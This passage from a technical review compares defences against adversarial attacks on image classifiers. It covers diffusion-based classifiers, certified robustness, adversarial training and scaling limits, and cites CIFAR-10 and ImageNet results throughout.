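Fetaya and colleagues then blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends got low likelihoods, and only 0.5% of the pairs stayed above the detection threshold all the way. On CIFAR-10, every blend stayed above it, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than real photographs. (As described above, density models can also give high likelihoods to entirely unfamiliar images.)

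An attack that starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original exploits this. It never succeeded against the MNIST models once it also had to evade detection. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time, within an L2 distance of 0.13, about a quarter of the usual limit.

To find the cause, they put MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but blends between the images again got high likelihoods. Since the digits were as easy to recognise as before, the difficulty seems to come from variation unrelated to the label. These were flow models, which compute exact likelihoods in a single pass. Diffusion models might behave differently because they learn from noisy images as well as clean ones.

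### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They also proved that if the classifier used the ideal denoiser described earlier, computed separately for each class, its error for a class would depend on how far the submitted image lies from the weighted average of that class's images. It would therefore behave roughly like a rule that copies the label of the nearest example. In their test, the classifier with the ideal denoiser kept 100% accuracy under attacks of 8/255 per value and attacks of L2 length 0.5.

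This result is less impressive than it sounds because the ideal model's set included the test images. An attack of 8/255 per pixel moves an image by at most 1.74, so the original remains the nearest example unless a photograph of another class lies within about 3.5 of it. The result does not show how such a classifier would treat a photograph outside its set. The trained diffusion classifier reached only 35.94% under the per-pixel attack.

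Chen and colleagues suspected that attacked images lie where the trained model estimates the density poorly, or where the bound on the likelihood is loose. They therefore added a step before the classification that moves the image to a more probable place:

$$\min_{\hat x}\; \mathbb{E}_{n,\sigma}\Big[w_\sigma\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat x + \sigma n,\, \sigma) - n\big\|^2\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\hat x - x'\|_\infty \le 8/255.$$

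The error does not depend on a label, because the correct one is unknown. The step makes five gradient updates, each at one randomly chosen noise level. Too small a limit on how far the image can move prevents the step from undoing the attack, while too large a limit may let the image turn into one of another class. PixelDefend had the same aim, but here the diffusion model also classifies the image. The two stages form the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

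| CIFAR-10 classifier | No attack | 8/255 per value | L2 length of 0.5 | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score-based generative classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Likelihood step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| RDC (both) | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

The earlier classifier in the top row also used a score-based model and Bayes' rule, but calculated the likelihood by integration. Its complete failure repeats the lesson of the Boltzmann machine. Against per-pixel changes, most of RDC's robustness comes from the likelihood step, which gives an ordinary classifier 71.68%. Replacing that classifier with the diffusion classifier adds only 4 points. Against L2 changes, the diffusion classifier is robust even without the likelihood step.

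### How hard were the attacks?

Chen and colleagues attacked RDC with AutoAttack, using gradients that treat the likelihood step as if it returned its input unchanged. This shortcut made DiffPure look far too robust in later tests, so it needs checking here. Exact gradients required so much memory that the team could compute them only for a version of RDC with one update instead of five. Robust accuracy there was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the shortcut. The small gap is reassuring, but it could grow with more updates because errors in the gradient can build up.

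They also tried to produce attacked images that already had a low denoising error, so that the likelihood step would leave them unchanged. This attack was no stronger than the standard one, and RDC kept 77.54% accuracy against it. They measured how much the gradients varied between random draws as well. By this measure, DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random as RDC's, so randomness, the main difficulty in attacking DiffPure, is a much smaller obstacle to attacking RDC.

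Some doubts remain about the diffusion classifier's robustness. Using one random noise level per update in the likelihood step, instead of all of them, greatly increased the measured robustness, and Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra randomness. DiffPure's gains from randomness shrank when attackers averaged over more draws. The warping result is also surprisingly good. The diffusion classifier alone had exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack, even though the attack ran for 100 optimisation steps and cut DiffPure's accuracy to 12.89%. Either the diffusion classifier is insensitive to slight warping, or the attack did not work properly on it.

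All of these figures come from 512 test images, so the 75.67% has a standard error of about 2 points.

### A certificate for noisy images

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), by Chen, Dong and colleagues in the same group, resolved some of these doubts with proofs. The proofs rely on the fact that a diffusion classifier averages its errors over Gaussian noise. Moving the image slightly only moves the centre of that noise, so the average can change only gradually, even if the network is erratic at individual points. This limits how fast the class probabilities can change, and the gap between the top two classes then gives a certified radius.

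The resulting guarantee is weak because it assumes the probabilities change at the maximum rate along the attacker's whole path. The radius can therefore never exceed 0.39, and it averaged only 0.156.

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii but requires a classifier that can label noisy copies. One could denoise each copy and then apply the diffusion classifier, but Chen and colleagues found a better way, which they call a noised diffusion classifier. Let $x_\tau$ be a noisy copy, and let D be the denoiser. The classifier denoises the copy once without a label, to get a reference image. It then adds further noise to the copy, up to each higher level t, and denoises the result under every label. The winning class has the smallest total

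$$\sum_{t > \tau} w_t\,\big\|D(x_\tau) - D(x_t,\, y)\big\|^2.$$

The reference image stands in for the clean image, which would be the natural comparison but is unknown. Chen and colleagues also derived an exact lower bound on the likelihood of a noisy image, but the version with the reference image did better because it acts like an average over many such bounds.

Each noisy copy gives one vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and no other class has more than $p_B$, the certified radius is

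$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

which equals the earlier formula when $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The certificate therefore comes from the noise and the vote, and it would hold even if the likelihoods were wrong. Better likelihoods only make the votes more often correct and more decisive.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
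|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, then diffusion classifier | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| Noised diffusion classifier, exact bound, 100 levels | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Noised diffusion classifier, reference image, 100 levels | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| The same with 1,000 levels | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |

Chen and colleagues also compare their method with the one-step denoiser of Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors. They list it at 56.2% for a radius of 0.5, but that is without further training of the classifier. With that training it reached 65.5%, so a fairer comparison puts the lead at about 5 points instead of 14. The noised diffusion classifier needs no data beyond CIFAR-10, whereas both competing methods used classifiers also trained on ImageNet photographs.

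These proofs make the earlier L2 results much more believable. No attack of length 0.5 or less can push the noised classifier's accuracy below 70.7%, which is close to the 76.95% that the plain diffusion classifier kept under attack, although the two are different classifiers. The proofs don't support RDC's 75.67% under the per-pixel limit, because a certificate covering that limit would need an L2 radius of 1.74.

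### The cost of one run per class

A plain diffusion classifier runs its denoiser once for every class and noise level. Ten classes and 1,000 noise levels take 10,000 runs per image, and ImageNet's thousand classes would take a million. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer of RDC's network so that it predicts the noise for all ten classes at once, which removes the factor of ten but requires more training. Using fewer noise levels also saves time, but it clearly lowered robust accuracy and barely changed clean accuracy, so tests on ordinary images would not reveal the damage.

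For the noised classifiers, they reuse the same noisy images for all classes and quickly narrow down the candidate classes. They report that this reduces computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Even so, with 1,000 noise levels, each noisy copy would need about 1,000 denoiser runs, and a certificate based on 10,000 copies would need about ten million. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still give the amount of computation as the reason such classifiers are impractical to deploy or to test fully on ImageNet.

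*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) avoids the separate runs by turning the submitted image into one of several fixed pictures, each representing a class. It reports robust accuracies about 32 to 34 points above those of an ordinary ResNet-18 under two adaptive attacks, with a smaller network. However, the method no longer measures how well the image fits each class, which was the original appeal of a generative classifier. RDC does measure this, but it doesn't use the result to reject images and always returns the class with the lowest error.

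### Who else has attacked them?

No independent attack on diffusion classifiers from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available. This is a serious gap because outside tests of several purifiers found roughly half the reported robustness, or less. The RobustBench leaderboard does not fill the gap, since its rules exclude RDC for its randomness and its optimisation step. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that its diffusion classifiers were much more accurate than ordinary ones under three standard attacks, but here too the method's own developers ran the test.

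Complicated defences are also harder to test, which is why *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) picked an earlier generative classifier as one of its targets. That classifier combines reconstruction errors, label errors and several probabilities for every class. The paper recommends simple attacks on the most important parts of a defence. For RDC, such an attack might directly target the difference between two classes' denoising errors and average over many random draws of the likelihood step.

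The closest independent evidence concerns a different design, in which a small trained classifier takes a diffusion model's internal activations as input. Huang and colleagues re-tested a published defence of this type and found that its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the defence's randomness. They also built a version with fixed noise, which resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network but needed training on attacked images to be competitive against larger ones.

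## How does denoising compare with training against attacks?

Adversarial training gives a classifier the correct labels of attacked images, so nothing has to clean the input first. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs a short PGD attack on the current network, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. The next step attacks the updated network, so the training examples change as the classifier's weaknesses change.

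Adversarial training puts labelled examples in the blind spots, where random noise hardly ever lands. In the toy example with 1,001 coordinates, an attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.02 lowers the score from 1 to −1.02, which gives a logistic loss of about 1.33. Without the 1,000 leftover weights, the same attack would lower the score only to 0.98, and the loss would be about 0.32. Removing those weights lowers the loss by about 1.0 in adversarial training, compared with 0.0004 in training on random noise of the same size.

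Adversarial training supervises the model only on images within ε of a training photograph, and it depends on PGD finding the worst change within that distance. It also assumes that every image within that distance has the photograph's label.

### What adversarial training costs

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as one without it. Robust classifiers also tend to need larger networks, because a boundary that avoids a whole ball around each image is more complicated than one that only separates the images.

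Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are close to 100%, but an adversarially trained network in a comparison by Huang and colleagues labelled only 84.62% of unaltered images correctly, and 55.27% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Some of the loss on unaltered images may be unavoidable. If fragile patterns carry real information about the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a classifier that ignores them loses that information.

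Training against attacks gives weaker protection against changes that the training did not include. Two networks with the same architecture were each trained with 50 million generated images, one on attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 and the other on attacks with an L2 length of about 0.5. Under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5, the first network labelled 69.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the second labelled 84.86% correctly.

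A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on certain features, and that someone has to specify the possible attacks in advance. The 15-point gap supports the second objection. It also shows that some robustness carries over, since an ordinary network would get almost every such image wrong.

### Diffusion models as a source of training images

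Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, where accuracy on attacked test images falls during training while the training loss is still improving. Training on more images helps, and a diffusion model can generate them.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 photographs and images generated by the elucidating diffusion model (EDM). EDM had been trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifiers. It generated each image for a chosen class, which served as the label. Real photographs made up 20% to 30% of each training batch.

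The quality of the generator mattered a great deal. With a million EDM images, a medium-sized network reached a robust accuracy of 63.35%, almost the same as an earlier network of that size trained with 100 million images from an older diffusion model (63.38%). Wang and colleagues could not tell the two generators' images apart by eye, but EDM had a lower (better) FID, 1.97 compared with 3.17. They report that the EDM images eliminated robust overfitting.

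The generated images fill gaps between photographs, and adversarial training covers the space around each image. Both seem necessary. Stutz and colleagues had found that more ordinary data barely helped against ordinary attacks unless the training was adversarial.

Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal activations. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, gives a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of a clean image and the classifier an attacked copy. A small added network predicts the diffusion model's activations from the classifier's, and an extra term in the loss trains the classifier to make that prediction more accurate. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model or the added network.

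The table shows results under AutoAttack, in per cent. WideResNet is a convolutional network whose two numbers give its depth and width, ConvNeXt is a newer one, and ViT is a transformer. The networks differ in size and training length, so only comparisons between rows with the same network isolate the effect of the training method.

| Budget | Network | Generated images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
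| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| | ViT-B/2 with alignment | 50 million | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 95.54 | 84.86 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 | 49.40 |
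| | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 54.34 |
| | ConvNeXt-B with alignment | 4 million | 76.30 | 56.42 |

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the per-pixel limit, a 2020 network with a robust accuracy of 60.04% ranks only 33rd. Progress at the top has been slower lately. The 73.71% result dates from 2024, and Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result, from February 2026, is lower, though their network is different and much smaller.

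One of their control experiments tested whether denoising teaches a network more than noise alone. They trained a network with the diffusion model's encoder design to classify noisy images, then used its activations for the alignment. Robust accuracy was 62.62% with this network's activations, 64.09% with the diffusion model's, and 63.35% without any alignment. The useful features therefore came from learning to recover the image, not from noisy inputs alone.

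### Denoised images as training examples

In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024) add a random amount of noise to a training photograph, denoise it in one step and train the classifier to give the result the photograph's label. Generating a picture, by comparison, takes many denoising steps.

When a lot of noise is added, the denoised image may no longer show the original object, and some denoised dogs look more like buildings. The labels on such images are then wrong, but this does little harm because the images are also visibly poor, and the classifier learns to be less confident on poor images. This would not work if the denoiser produced a sharp picture of the wrong thing, so Sastry and colleagues avoid denoising in several steps.

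On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as blur and noise, but no attacks, DiffAug raised a ResNet-50's accuracy at the highest severity from 17.87% to 20.87%. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (76.15% to 75.95%). For adversarial robustness, Sastry and colleagues measured certified accuracy, using a denoiser in front of a vision transformer and 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 photographs. DiffAug raised certified accuracy from 36.3% to 40.3% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and from 25.5% to 32.5% at 1.0. We can't compare these gains with the AutoAttack results above because the classifier relies on smoothing for its certificate.

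Sastry and colleagues also proved a formula for how the ideal denoiser reacts to small changes in its input:

$$\frac{\partial D^*(\tilde x)}{\partial \tilde x} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid \tilde x].$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If those images don't vary in some direction, changing the input in that direction doesn't change the denoiser's output, so an attacker's gradient through the denoiser is zero in that direction. The formula explains why, in the toy example, the gradient was zero in the unused coordinates and the slope was 1/σ² at x = 0.

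This explains why gradients through a denoiser tend to outline visible objects, as the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers do. In both cases, the label should change only if the attacker changes something that could plausibly differ in a real image. The ideal denoiser gets this property from the data distribution, whereas adversarial training penalises the violations an attack finds. The successful attacks on DiffPure show that a trained denoiser can fall far short of the ideal.

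### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network on data from seven versions of image generators and fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic generated images, one of the formulas is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

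where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, but E remains however large the network and dataset become.

The formulas were useful for planning because they indicated that Wang and colleagues' largest network had too many weights for its amount of data. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger run reached the 73.71% in the table.

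They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching their estimate of human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This prediction is uncertain because it extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the compute of their best run and assumes current training methods, which a better algorithm could improve on.

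To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network mislabelled. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of another class.

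If the three people had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The sample was only three colleagues, so the agreement could be partly luck. They also found some of the original photographs hard to label, although their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. Still, the invalid images are strong evidence that the usual attack budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

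### When the attack works on people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) studied this effect on larger photographs. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier and three adversarially trained versions, then showed the altered images to 119 people for a fifth of a second each. The participants chose from nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

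Attacks on the ordinary classifier hardly affected people's answers. Attacks of length 30 on a classifier trained against L2 changes of length 3 led people to give answers that didn't match the original photograph about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Random changes of length 30 did not affect people's judgements, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which cites the study's supplementary material.

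Confusion may account for some of the 90%, because participants had to pick a category even if they saw nothing clearly. But it would not explain why so many chose the attacker's target. The short viewing time does not seem to be the cause either, since the results were similar for times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds.

A change of length 30 corresponds to about 20/255 per colour value, five times the standard ImageNet budget, so the experiment doesn't show that people misjudge images attacked within that budget. But 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Gaziv and colleagues also found that changes had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on an adversarially trained classifier.

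If an attack changes an image of a dog so that people see a cat, the image is no longer an adversarial example, and a classifier that still labels it "dog" is arguably wrong. Training with a large enough ε would force a classifier to make such mistakes. A better goal than closing every gap is for the classifier's answer to change when a person's would. A fixed distance cannot express that goal, because random and chosen changes of the same length have such different effects on what people see.

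The same difference weakens the argument that a classifier must have a gap in its training if it tolerates random changes but fails on chosen ones. People show the same pattern when the chosen change alters what an image depicts, so one has to look at the altered image to tell whether the classifier has a gap or the content has changed. Denoising cannot help when the content has changed either. If an attack has produced a plausible picture of a cat, an accurate denoiser should return a cat.

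### The four defences side by side

| Defence | Proven guarantee | Changes covered | Work to label one image | Testing | CIFAR-10 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification (DiffPure) | None | No fixed set; fails against broad, smooth changes | About 100 denoiser runs per purified copy | Several outside re-tests, with much lower scores than the original | 39% at 8/255, vote of ten, 256 images |
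| Smoothing with a one-step denoiser | Yes | L2 changes within the certified radius | One denoiser run and one classifier run per noisy copy; usually 10,000 or more copies for a certificate | A proof that covers every attack within the radius | 65.5% certified at L2 of 0.5 |
| Diffusion classifier | Small radius for the plain version, larger with a vote over noisy copies | L2 changes within the radius; others only by experiment | Up to 10,000 denoiser runs for ten classes | Attacks by its own developers | 76% at 8/255, 512 images |
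| Adversarial training | None | Mainly the kind and size of change used in training | One classifier run | AutoAttack, on a public leaderboard | 74% at 8/255, 10,000 images |

The last column cannot be used to rank the defences, because it mixes a certified lower bound with upper bounds from attacks. The diffusion classifier's 76% was measured on a small sample with an attack that used approximate gradients, so it is weaker evidence of robustness than the 74% for adversarial training.

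Even at the same L2 limit of 0.5, the comparison is uncertain. Adversarial training scores 84.86% under AutoAttack and the best certified diffusion classifier described above reaches 70.7%, but the first figure could overstate true robust accuracy and the second could understate it. Adversarial training probably still has the advantage, because AutoAttack has been fairly reliable for deterministic networks like these. Adversarially trained networks also label an image in a single pass.

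Combining denoising with adversarial training has not worked well. In the tests described earlier, neither PixelDefend nor a realistic compressor made adversarially trained classifiers more robust.
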